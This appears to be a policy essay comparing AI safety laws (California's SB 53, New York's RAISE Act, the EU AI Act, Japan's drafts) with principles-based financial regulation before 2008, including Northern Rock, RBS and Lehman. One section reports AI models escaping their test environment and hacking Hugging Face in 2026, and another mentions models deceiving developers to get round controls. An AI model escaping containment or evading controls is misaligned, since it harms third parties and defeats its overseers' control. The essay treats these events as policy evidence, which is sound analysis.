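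The decision directly supports the argument for binding duties, because no regulator had to agree to the change and Anthropic gave competition as a reason. But it does not show that the company became careless. Two months later, even without the pledge, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of the security flaws the model could find.

Anthropic's reasons also raise two problems for lawmakers. A developer bound by one country's law can make the same complaint about rivals in another country. And if a company with full access to its own models cannot tell whether they have crossed a threshold, a regulator will find that threshold hard to enforce.

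### Binding goals under close oversight

Schuett and colleagues recommend that the law start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level. A Japanese guideline could use the same wording, but their proposal would back it with oversight. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. The regulator would have the power to investigate and correct practices that violate the principle. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent experts would also test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies had followed their own safety policies.

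Under this proposal, the law becomes more specific as people learn what works, though some duties can be specific from the start. A regulator can already list the kinds of information a developer must report about a model. Rules on safeguards against misuse should stay general for longer, because the best techniques keep changing. For several years, developers mainly used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues cited research suggesting that intervening in how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. A law that required the older technique would have discouraged companies from trying the newer one. A standard could instead state how well a model must resist attempts to get round its restrictions, known as "jailbreaking".

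The proposal depends on several assumptions, which its authors set out openly:

- Nobody yet understands the risks or the safeguards well enough to write good detailed rules.
- Developers are in the best position to invent safeguards, since they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them full access to models.
- Regulators can judge a company's plan more easily than they can write one.
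- The few companies at the frontier are rich enough to cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but they admit that this does not settle whether to use principles or rules. An untrustworthy company may abuse the freedom a principle gives it, or follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. They want governments to build up regulators' expertise urgently, because someone has to watch what the company does in either case. Without that expertise, a binding principle would leave developers about as free as a guideline does.

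### Making companies plan

Management-based regulation is similar to setting binding goals, but the law instead requires a firm to write its own plan for finding and controlling risks, carry it out and keep it up to date. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, propose this approach for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for a regulator to specify the right design in advance. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, will not end racial discrimination if a model can infer race from postal codes.

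Under their proposal, a firm would document what its system is for and how it could fail or cause harm. The law could also require it to use red teaming, open its records to the regulator and let outsiders audit its plan. The firm would follow the same plan-do-check-act routine that METI used for the inner cycle of agile governance, but it would break the law if it didn't.

A duty to plan differs from a duty to reach an outcome. A developer that wrote a thorough plan and followed every step could still release a dangerous model, which would meet a pure planning duty but violate a principle that required acceptable risk. Coglianese and Crum partly address this by suggesting stricter demands for more dangerous systems, up to requiring a regulator to approve the firm's plan. They also accept prescriptive rules for well-understood problems. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis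 line details when a user asks for self-harm instructions.

Some evidence suggests that the method works elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to plan for prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the government required food companies to plan for safety. But pollution and food poisoning happen every year, so regulators can measure them and see which plans fail. A developer's plan to prevent a biological attack might look successful for years because nobody had attempted an attack.

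### Fixed limits and approval in advance

People who favour fixed limits do not want safety to depend on a judgement that developers and regulators may get wrong. Schuett and colleagues say such a regime could include a list of permitted training methods, a list of capabilities no model may have, or a cap on the computing power used in training. They compare it with US nuclear regulation, which began with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later moved towards principles. They think this order could suit AI if good safety measures already existed, people outside the companies could develop them equally well, and legal certainty were a main aim. In 2024 they did not think those conditions held.

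A strong argument for requiring approval in advance is that a fine comes after the damage, which may be impossible to undo. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would impose binding duties on frontier developers, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and, on request, hand over information about their systems, including code and weights. They could not release a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

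Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a much stricter limit in November 2025. Under their draft international agreement, nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring. They argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe or can reliably tell how close a model is to superintelligence, so the limit should apply to something inspectors can verify, such as large collections of chips. Their proposal is the clearest recent case for a fixed limit because it does not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe.

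It is also extremely restrictive. In May 2024, the AI Strategy Team in Japan's Cabinet Office put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the proposed cap. The agreement would ban training new models on the scale of those people already use every day, and it would need the United States, China and most other countries with advanced chips to join. Whether the restrictions are justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

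Approval before release is less burdensome than a cap, but it loses the cap's main advantage because an official still has to know whether the model is safe, as when reviewing a safety case. If the tests are poor, a dangerous model can gain official approval. But requiring approval makes the company wait for the official's decision, whereas under a system of later penalties the company can release the model before the official acts.

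### California: publish a plan and follow it

Current laws are much closer to binding goals than to fixed limits. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

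SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. With each new model, they must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

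According to McGuireWoods (2025), a developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it, but only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and each violation, including a false or misleading statement, carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

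SB 53 is almost purely management-based regulation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say the law trusts companies to design their own safeguards and empowers government bodies to verify what companies say about them. They see it as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law requires companies to produce evidence that could support a better policy.

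But SB 53 does not require a developer to keep risk below a set level. It holds the company to its own plan, which the company can change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A pledge to pause written into the plan would bind the company only until it rewrote the plan. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to explain its change of mind, which Anthropic did voluntarily.

### The first serious incident fell outside the law

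In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI itself reported the hack, but none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

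Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold is high, because most of the events that count as critical safety incidents involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at a software company does not fit easily into any of these categories.

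Several people then moved towards stricter law:

- Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said the narrower law had been a mistake.
- OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents.
- In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports.
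- Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general.

Supporters of soft law can fairly point out that the public learned of the incident through a voluntary disclosure, not a mandatory report. The incident also fits their warning that a precise rule may not cover a new kind of danger. But a broader duty to report any escape from a test environment would have covered it, regardless of how the model works. The better lesson is that reporting duties should be drafted to include near misses, from which a regulator has most to learn. SB 53 requires a report only after deaths or clear signs of a catastrophe.

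### New York and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

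New York's final Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This feature, which New York kept and SB 53 lacks, lets officials add detail without a new statute. Schuett and colleagues recommend something close to this. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

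The federal government could challenge any of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they judged to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These are binding goals, because the Act requires companies to reduce systemic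 risks without specifying how.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it that year. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show its compliance in some other way.

Signatories must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each new model before they put it on the market. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by criteria they set themselves. This resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped from its policy, except that an outside authority can question the criteria and the result.

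The main duties in December 2026 compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Much the same as in California | Summary of training data |
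| What they give the authorities | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | Notice of reaching the threshold; documentation on request; incident reports. Code signatories add a framework and model reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
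| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. A single $1 million fine would be trivial for such a company, although repeated violations and bad publicity would add to the cost.

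The European Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, whereas California's SB 53 gives no official the power to hold back a model. The EU's duties have applied for over a year, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

### Japan's own draft of 2024

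Japan considered binding duties before it chose soft law. In February 2024, members of the Liberal Democratic Party's project team on AI published an outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Under it, the government would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale. Those companies would have to set up safeguards such as testing safety in high-risk areas, protecting unreleased weights, and sharing information about risks with the government and one another. Industry would work out the detailed standards. Companies would report regularly on compliance, and the state could inspect them, order corrections and impose penalties.

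The outline combined binding goals with industry standards, much as the EU later did. Three months after the outline, the AI Strategy Team seriously considered a similar idea in an official paper. The team kept soft law as the basis of Japan's policy but said the government should examine whether developers of high-impact models also needed legal duties. If so, a statute could set the basic duties on handling risks and providing information, and an expert body such as Japan's AISI could work out the details with industry. The team called this "co-regulation" and noted that some people expected such rules to make the public more confident about using AI.

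The same paper raised the familiar doubts about using size to measure risk and about discouraging companies. It added that the government might struggle to enforce duties against foreign developers that provide services online.

By early 2025, the United States had revoked its own reporting duties for AI developers, and Japan's Liberal Democratic Party had lost its majority. The Japanese government settled on the AI Promotion Act instead.

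Few of these reasons answer the argument from competition. The problem with size is a reason to define the covered companies differently. The change in Washington made it harder for Japan to act alone, but it also removed a foreign duty that might have protected people in Japan. The difficulty with foreign companies is a more serious objection, but soft law has the same difficulty and fewer tools to deal with it. By November 2026 the government was returning to binding duties and penalties.

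### Do thresholds go out of date too quickly?

DeepSeek's model of January 2025 shows how a compute threshold can fail. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, "active" ones are those it uses at each step, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underneath. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's.

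Schuett and colleagues defend computing power as a first filter, though they accept that it is only a rough guide to capability, and that capability is only a rough guide to risk. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it may not learn what the model can do until afterwards. Models above a computing threshold then get a proper risk assessment, and the result determines whether further duties apply.

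Lawmakers have also built in ways to update the filter. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, and can classify a model that falls below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. California's Department of Technology must assess the state's law every year and recommend updates. These can include new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

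New York's amendments replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and using it spares small firms the paperwork. But revenue doesn't measure a model's danger, so a small company with a very capable and cheap model would escape the heaviest duties.

An outdated threshold does less harm when it determines who must file reports than when it determines which models are legal. An error in a reporting rule leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missing report, while the same error in a legal limit can ban a useful product or let a dangerous one through. The objection that thresholds become outdated is therefore much stronger against fixed limits than against the laws now in force, provided that officials can add models that the threshold misses.

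### Can regulators judge a safety plan?

It is plausible that officials can judge a plan more easily than they can write one. Someone who could not design a bridge may still notice that the engineer never tested it in high wind. A safety case also puts the burden of explanation on the developer. But a reviewer can find only the gaps that someone has thought to look for, and a company's own researchers will usually know more about a new model than the reviewer does.

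Schuett and colleagues would let regulators call on independent experts until regulators have enough of their own. California took a step in that direction in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). Singer and colleagues still think California must strengthen its supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models.

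Relying on outside experts might reduce officials' ignorance, but it could also bring them closer to the companies they regulate. The AI Strategy Team warned in 2024 that AI's opacity could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. To address this, it proposed using private companies' expertise in enforcement and gathering specialists in a body such as Japan's AISI. The pool of experts is small. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports.

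Some duties take much less technical skill to enforce than others. A lawyer can establish that a company missed a reporting deadline, broke its own published framework or punished an employee for speaking up. SB 53 consists mostly of duties like these, so a state with few AI specialists can enforce much of it. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks requires more protection, but enforcing it takes far more expertise because the AI Office has to decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough.

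## Principles-based financial regulation before the 2008 crisis

Britain had already tried binding goals on a large scale in financial regulation. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 created a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which relied on principles-based regulation. This approach set broad, legally binding standards and left much of the detail to each firm. Several banks the FSA supervised needed government rescues in 2007 and 2008, including Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). The FSA could fine firms, demand information and restrict their business, so a lack of legal powers did not cause its failure.

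### Eleven binding principles

The FSA's rulebook opened with eleven Principles for Businesses, each a sentence or two long. Four covered how a firm ran itself, requiring it to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, control its affairs responsibly, and keep adequate financial resources. One required proper conduct in markets. Five protected customers by requiring fair treatment, clear communication, fair handling of conflicts of interest, suitable advice and safe custody of assets. The last required a firm to be open with its regulators.

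A firm that broke a principle could face a fine even if it had followed every detailed rule. In 2005 the FSA made Citigroup's London securities business pay nearly £14 million under the principles about skill and control. The business had sold billions of euros of government bonds within seconds and then bought some back at lower prices. The law professor Julia Black writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that the FSA's first leaders had promised not to punish firms for breaching a principle alone. But in 2007–08, 44% of the FSA's enforcement actions rested solely on principles, up from 30% a year earlier.

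The FSA's regulation was goal-based but not soft law, and it kept many prescriptive rules. The handbook ran to several thousand pages, partly because European law required much of the detail.

In April 2007 the FSA announced a move towards "more principles-based" regulation (statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation*, 2007). Black lists the FSA's four reasons. Detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products. Regulation that focused on outcomes would last longer in a changing market. Senior managers and small firms could understand principles more easily than a mass of requirements. And a long rulebook encouraged firms to follow the letter of the rules and forget their purpose. METI made much the same case for agile governance 13 years later.

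The FSA had already cut its own money-laundering rules to two pages and relied on an industry group's guidance for the rest. It now began to "confirm" guidance that industry bodies wrote. A firm that followed confirmed guidance had some protection against punishment, and the FSA promised not to penalise a firm merely for departing from it.

Politicians also liked principles-based regulation because it helped London compete with New York for business. Black (2008) recounts in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that the consultancy McKinsey recommended a similar approach to New York's mayor and one of its senators, and that the US Treasury Secretary also wanted to move towards the British style.

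### Trust in senior managers

The FSA regulated too many firms to watch them all closely. Under its risk-based supervision, it scored each firm on how likely it was to run into trouble and how much damage its failure would do, and concentrated on the firms with the highest scores. An internal panel reviewed each large firm at set intervals. Between reviews, supervisors were to maintain "close and continuous" contact, which meant meeting managers regularly and reassessing the firm's risks as new issues arose.

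Supervisors mostly examined a firm's structures, procedures and reporting lines, and did not think it was their job to question its business strategy. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, later told a parliamentary committee that regulators had left it to managers to make "fundamentally sensible decisions". The FSA had to approve people for senior posts, but according to Black, it treated approval largely as paperwork. It mainly checked whether applicants had criminal convictions, including for driving offences, and paid much less attention to whether they were competent to run a bank.

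### Northern Rock's supervision

Northern Rock had grown into Britain's fifth largest mortgage lender, with assets above £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). It could not attract enough savings to fund its growth, so it raised most of its money in financial markets. At the end of 2006, bonds backed by its mortgages supplied 40% of its funding, other wholesale borrowing (loans from banks and large investors) supplied 24%, and covered bonds, another kind of debt secured on mortgages, supplied 6%. Some of this borrowing came due within months, while the mortgages it funded lasted for decades, so the bank could carry on only if investors kept lending.

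An FSA panel reviewed Northern Rock in February 2006. Pollock (2008) reports in *FSA's many failings* that the bank's supervisors proposed a full assessment every two years, but the FSA extended the interval to three. The FSA did not require supervisors to give the panel any developed financial analysis, so they gave it none. A comparison with other banks might have drawn attention to Northern Rock's ambitious growth targets, thin profit margins and dependence on markets. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that the finance director's coming retirement was one of the few issues the panel marked for close attention.

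After the bank's collapse, the FSA asked its internal auditors to examine its supervision from January 2005 to August 2007. They published a summary in March 2008. The table draws on Pollock, The CFO and Moore (2008), in *The blame game*.

| What close supervision needed | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Supervisors who knew banking | Until February 2007, the teams in charge dealt mainly with insurance companies |
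| Regular contact with managers | Eight meetings: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five took place on a single day and two by telephone |
| Attention from senior staff | Three heads of department had responsibility in turn, and none met the bank's senior management |
| A plan to reduce known risks | None. No other high-impact firm lacked one |
| Written records | No formal records of key meetings before the 2006 review. For the 2007 meetings, a typed record of only part of one |

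Britain's five largest retail banks had an average of 43 such meetings in 2007.

The FSA did have warnings. In April 2007 the Bank of England warned that banks' growing use of wholesale funding would become dangerous if markets dried up. The auditors found that supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers about how changing markets threatened their business. The supervisors also did not enter the bank's growing risks in the FSA's database, which might have alerted senior staff. The department that oversaw large banks had lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew. The FSA had also assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash.

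### The run of September 2007

In August 2007, bad debts in the US mortgage market made banks wary of lending to one another. Northern Rock struggled to renew its loans and asked the Bank of England for help. The Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published by a committee of MPs in January 2008, gives the times at which the run began:

- At 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had received emergency support.
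- At 7 am on Friday, the authorities announced the terms. Long queues formed outside branches, and the bank's website collapsed.
- Over a few days, customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion, around a fifth of all retail deposits.
- On Monday 17 September, the Treasury promised to guarantee deposits, which ended the queues. Customers still took out another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

It was the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The government looked for a private buyer, found no acceptable offer, and nationalised the bank in February 2008.

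The British state was badly prepared for a large bank to fail. It had no special procedure for insolvent banks, so an ordinary insolvency would have kept savers from their money for months. The government considered winding down Northern Rock and repaying everyone. But the National Audit Office found that the bank closed accounts by hand and estimated that repayment would take up to 12 weeks, with mistakes in about a quarter of cases.

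The Treasury Committee blamed the directors first, for a "reckless business model", but also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The FSA's board accepted the criticism of its supervision but reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation. In the same statement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern*, the board also said that even acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome.

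The board judged itself too leniently, although nobody can prove it wrong. Northern Rock's dependence on markets was plain from its own accounts, and the FSA had the power to make it hold more cash reserves or grow more slowly. From January 2007, an FSA rule also required a bank to hold enough capital and liquid assets to leave no significant risk that it could not pay its debts on time. This goal was clear, binding and directly relevant to the danger, but it did little good because the FSA never seriously tested whether Northern Rock met it.

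### How Basel II let banks measure their own risk

Seven weeks before the run, Northern Rock announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. The FSA had just allowed it to use its own risk models under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, and the bank concluded that it had more capital than it needed.

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else loses out. The earlier agreement, Basel I, gave each type of loan a fixed risk weight and required

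capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

An ordinary mortgage had a weight of 50%. Basel II, published in 2004, let a large bank calculate the weight itself if its regulator approved. The bank estimated from its own data how often borrowers would default and how much it would then lose. It put those estimates into a formula set by the Basel Committee, a group of regulators and central banks. A model based on years of low losses might produce a weight of 15%.

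| | Fixed weight | Bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | £100 | £100 |
| Risk weight | 50% | 15% |
| Capital required | £4.00 | £1.20 |
| Lending allowed per £1 of capital | £25 | About £83 |

The mortgages are the same in both columns, but losses of just over 1% would wipe out the capital in the second. Much of the capital did not have to be ordinary shareholders' money, the most reliable kind. Temporary limits slowed the fall in requirements. A regulator could also demand extra capital from a particular bank, but it had to understand the models well enough to know when. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, in *Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2009), listed the FSA's inadequate understanding of the models' complexity and limits among the weaknesses of British supervision.

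Basel II was a detailed rule, but the regulated firm supplied the most important numbers. Its formula was precise, so the results looked objective even when the estimates were poor. In *Banking Crisis* (2009), the Commons Treasury Committee said that the Basel rules had failed to prevent the crisis and had arguably made it worse by distracting leading experts. Northern Rock is a good example of this distraction, since it ran out of cash and Basel II set no minimum for cash or other liquid assets.

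### RBS and the purchase of ABN AMRO

RBS, a much larger bank than Northern Rock, needed emergency loans from the Bank of England in October 2008, and the government eventually put in £45.5 billion of capital. In *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the board of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) blamed poor decisions by the bank's managers and directors (summarised in Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*), but said that weak global rules on capital and liquidity had made the crisis much more likely and that the FSA had not challenged RBS enough.

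At the end of 2007, RBS's highest-quality capital was only about 2% of its risk-weighted assets, by the stricter definition that regulators adopted after the crisis. The bank also depended heavily on short-term wholesale borrowing, and global rules allowed both.

RBS then led a group of three banks that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO for about €71 billion. It paid for its share mainly with debt, much of it due within a year, which weakened both its capital and its liquidity. Before bidding, RBS had received only "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from ABN AMRO, according to a passage Varma quotes in *RBS and ABN Amro Due Diligence*. RBS asked for more but got very little. Its board still backed the deal unanimously, and RBS completed it in October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock.

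The FSA had no formal duty to approve RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO, but it could have demanded so much extra capital that RBS would have had to reconsider. MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA should have stepped in (*FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO*).

The principles were little help to the FSA afterwards either. It investigated RBS's leaders but decided it had no case with a reasonable chance of success, because a bad commercial decision did not by itself break the rules. To punish someone, it would have had to show that their decision was clearly outside the range of what a reasonable banker might do, or that the bank's procedures were clearly deficient. The FSA did fine former Northern Rock executives in 2010 for misreporting mortgage arrears, which was much easier to prove than poor judgement.

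RBS is stronger evidence against the FSA's approach than Northern Rock is. At Northern Rock, supervisors fell far below the FSA's normal standard, so better management of the FSA might have solved the problem. At RBS, supervisors mostly met that standard, which was too low.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a softer approach to the big investment banks. US law gave no agency authority over their parent companies, according to Compliance Week, and the European Union wanted each group supervised as a whole. In 2004 the SEC offered to provide that supervision. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined, which spared their European operations direct EU oversight, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

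Unlike the FSA's principles, which were binding but in many cases vague, the SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entity programme was voluntary and used numerical measures. These included a capital ratio calculated by Basel methods, with 10% as the threshold for being well capitalised.

Bear Stearns came close to bankruptcy in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the central bank. The SEC's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General, reported in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that the firm had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff had known that Bear Stearns held too many mortgage investments, had assets about 33 times its shareholders' money, and managed its mortgage risks poorly, but they made little effort to get it to change. The SEC had also let the firms' internal auditors carry out checks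 that its rules assigned to outside auditors, and it had admitted four of the five firms to the programme before finishing its inspections of them.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the programme had less authority over firms because they could leave whenever they liked. By then it had no firms left to supervise, because two of the five had failed or sold themselves in an emergency, a third had agreed to a sale, and the last two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

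Cox was partly right. SEC staff asked Bear Stearns whether it was thinking of raising capital, but could not force it to. However, a firm that left the programme would have been exposed to EU supervision, so the threat to leave was weaker than Cox suggested. Cox was also asking Congress for more powers at the time, which gave him a reason to blame the law. His explanation does not account for the SEC's failure to press firms about problems its staff had already noticed.

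### The 12-to-1 cap that did not exist

The SEC's old capital rule for investment banks applied to the subsidiaries that traded securities for customers. It never limited borrowing by the parent companies, whose leverage people usually quote. Many accounts of the crisis therefore err in saying that in 2004 the SEC abolished a rule limiting the banks to $12 of debt for each dollar of capital, after which they borrowed 30 times their capital or more. Even for the subsidiaries, 12 was only a warning level in one method of calculation, whose actual limit was 15. The large firms had long used a different method, which tied their minimum capital to the money that customers owed them. Several of the parent companies had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006.

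The 2004 change did affect how the largest firms calculated their capital. The old rule required firms to mark down the value of their investments by fixed percentages to allow for possible losses. The new rule let the largest firms use their own models instead, much as Basel II did for banks.

### Firms under detailed rules failed too

Defenders of principles can point out that detailed rules did no better. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that supported much of the US mortgage market, had their own regulator and minimum capital requirements set by statute. They officially met those requirements in the summer of 2008, but the government took control of both in September. US banks, unlike British ones, faced a simple limit on leverage, yet Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, counted as "well capitalised" until its last days. A Senate investigation later found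 that the bank's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies in five years but had rarely made the bank correct them.

Lehman Brothers shows how a firm can follow a detailed rule while defeating its purpose. Lehman often raised cash through repos, in which a firm hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. A repo is in effect a loan, so the bonds normally stay on the borrower's books. But a US accounting rule treated a repo as a sale if the borrower gave up control of the bonds. Accountants assumed the borrower kept control if the cash it received was nearly enough to buy them back.

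Lehman therefore handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, argued that the cash no longer covered nearly all the cost of replacing the bonds, and recorded the deal as a sale. It called the deal "Repo 105". Just before the end of a quarter, it used the cash to repay debts. A few days later, after the new quarter began, it borrowed again to buy the bonds back.

Suppose a bank has $140 of assets and $10 of shareholders' money, so its leverage is 14 to 1. It hands over $21 of bonds for $20 in cash, records the extra $1 as a claim, and uses the cash to repay $20 of debt. It now reports assets of $120 and leverage of 12 to 1, although it must soon buy the bonds back and still bears the risk on them.

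Lehman did this with about $50 billion of assets in the second quarter of 2008, which lowered its reported leverage ratio, by its preferred measure, from 13.9 to 12.1. Its auditors accepted the treatment. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, concluded in 2010 that the accounts had misled investors whether or not the deals satisfied the accounting rule.

Black calls such behaviour "creative compliance" and argues that a duty to act fairly or with integrity is much harder to get round. She also thinks good regulation needs detailed rules to support the principles, and principles that regulators can use against firms that exploit gaps in the rules. But US law already had a general ban on misleading investors, and it did not stop Lehman in time. Lehman had not told its supervisors at the SEC about Repo 105, and regulators cannot enforce a principle against a practice they don't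 know about.

### Principles, supervision or political pressure?

Black had warned in 2008 that principles could produce opposite results depending on the institutions around them. She described seven paradoxes:

- **Interpretation.** A principle can make the purpose of regulation clearer to some people and harder for others, especially lawyers, to interpret.
- **Communication.** It expresses what the regulator wants, but it can also get in the way of a clear message.
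- **Compliance.** It gives firms freedom to innovate, but uncertainty about what the regulator will accept may make them cautious.
- **Enforcement.** It gives a regulator flexibility, but the regulator may become timid, particularly if politicians do not support tough action.
- **Internal management.** It depends on firms' compliance departments, which were often too weak for the job.
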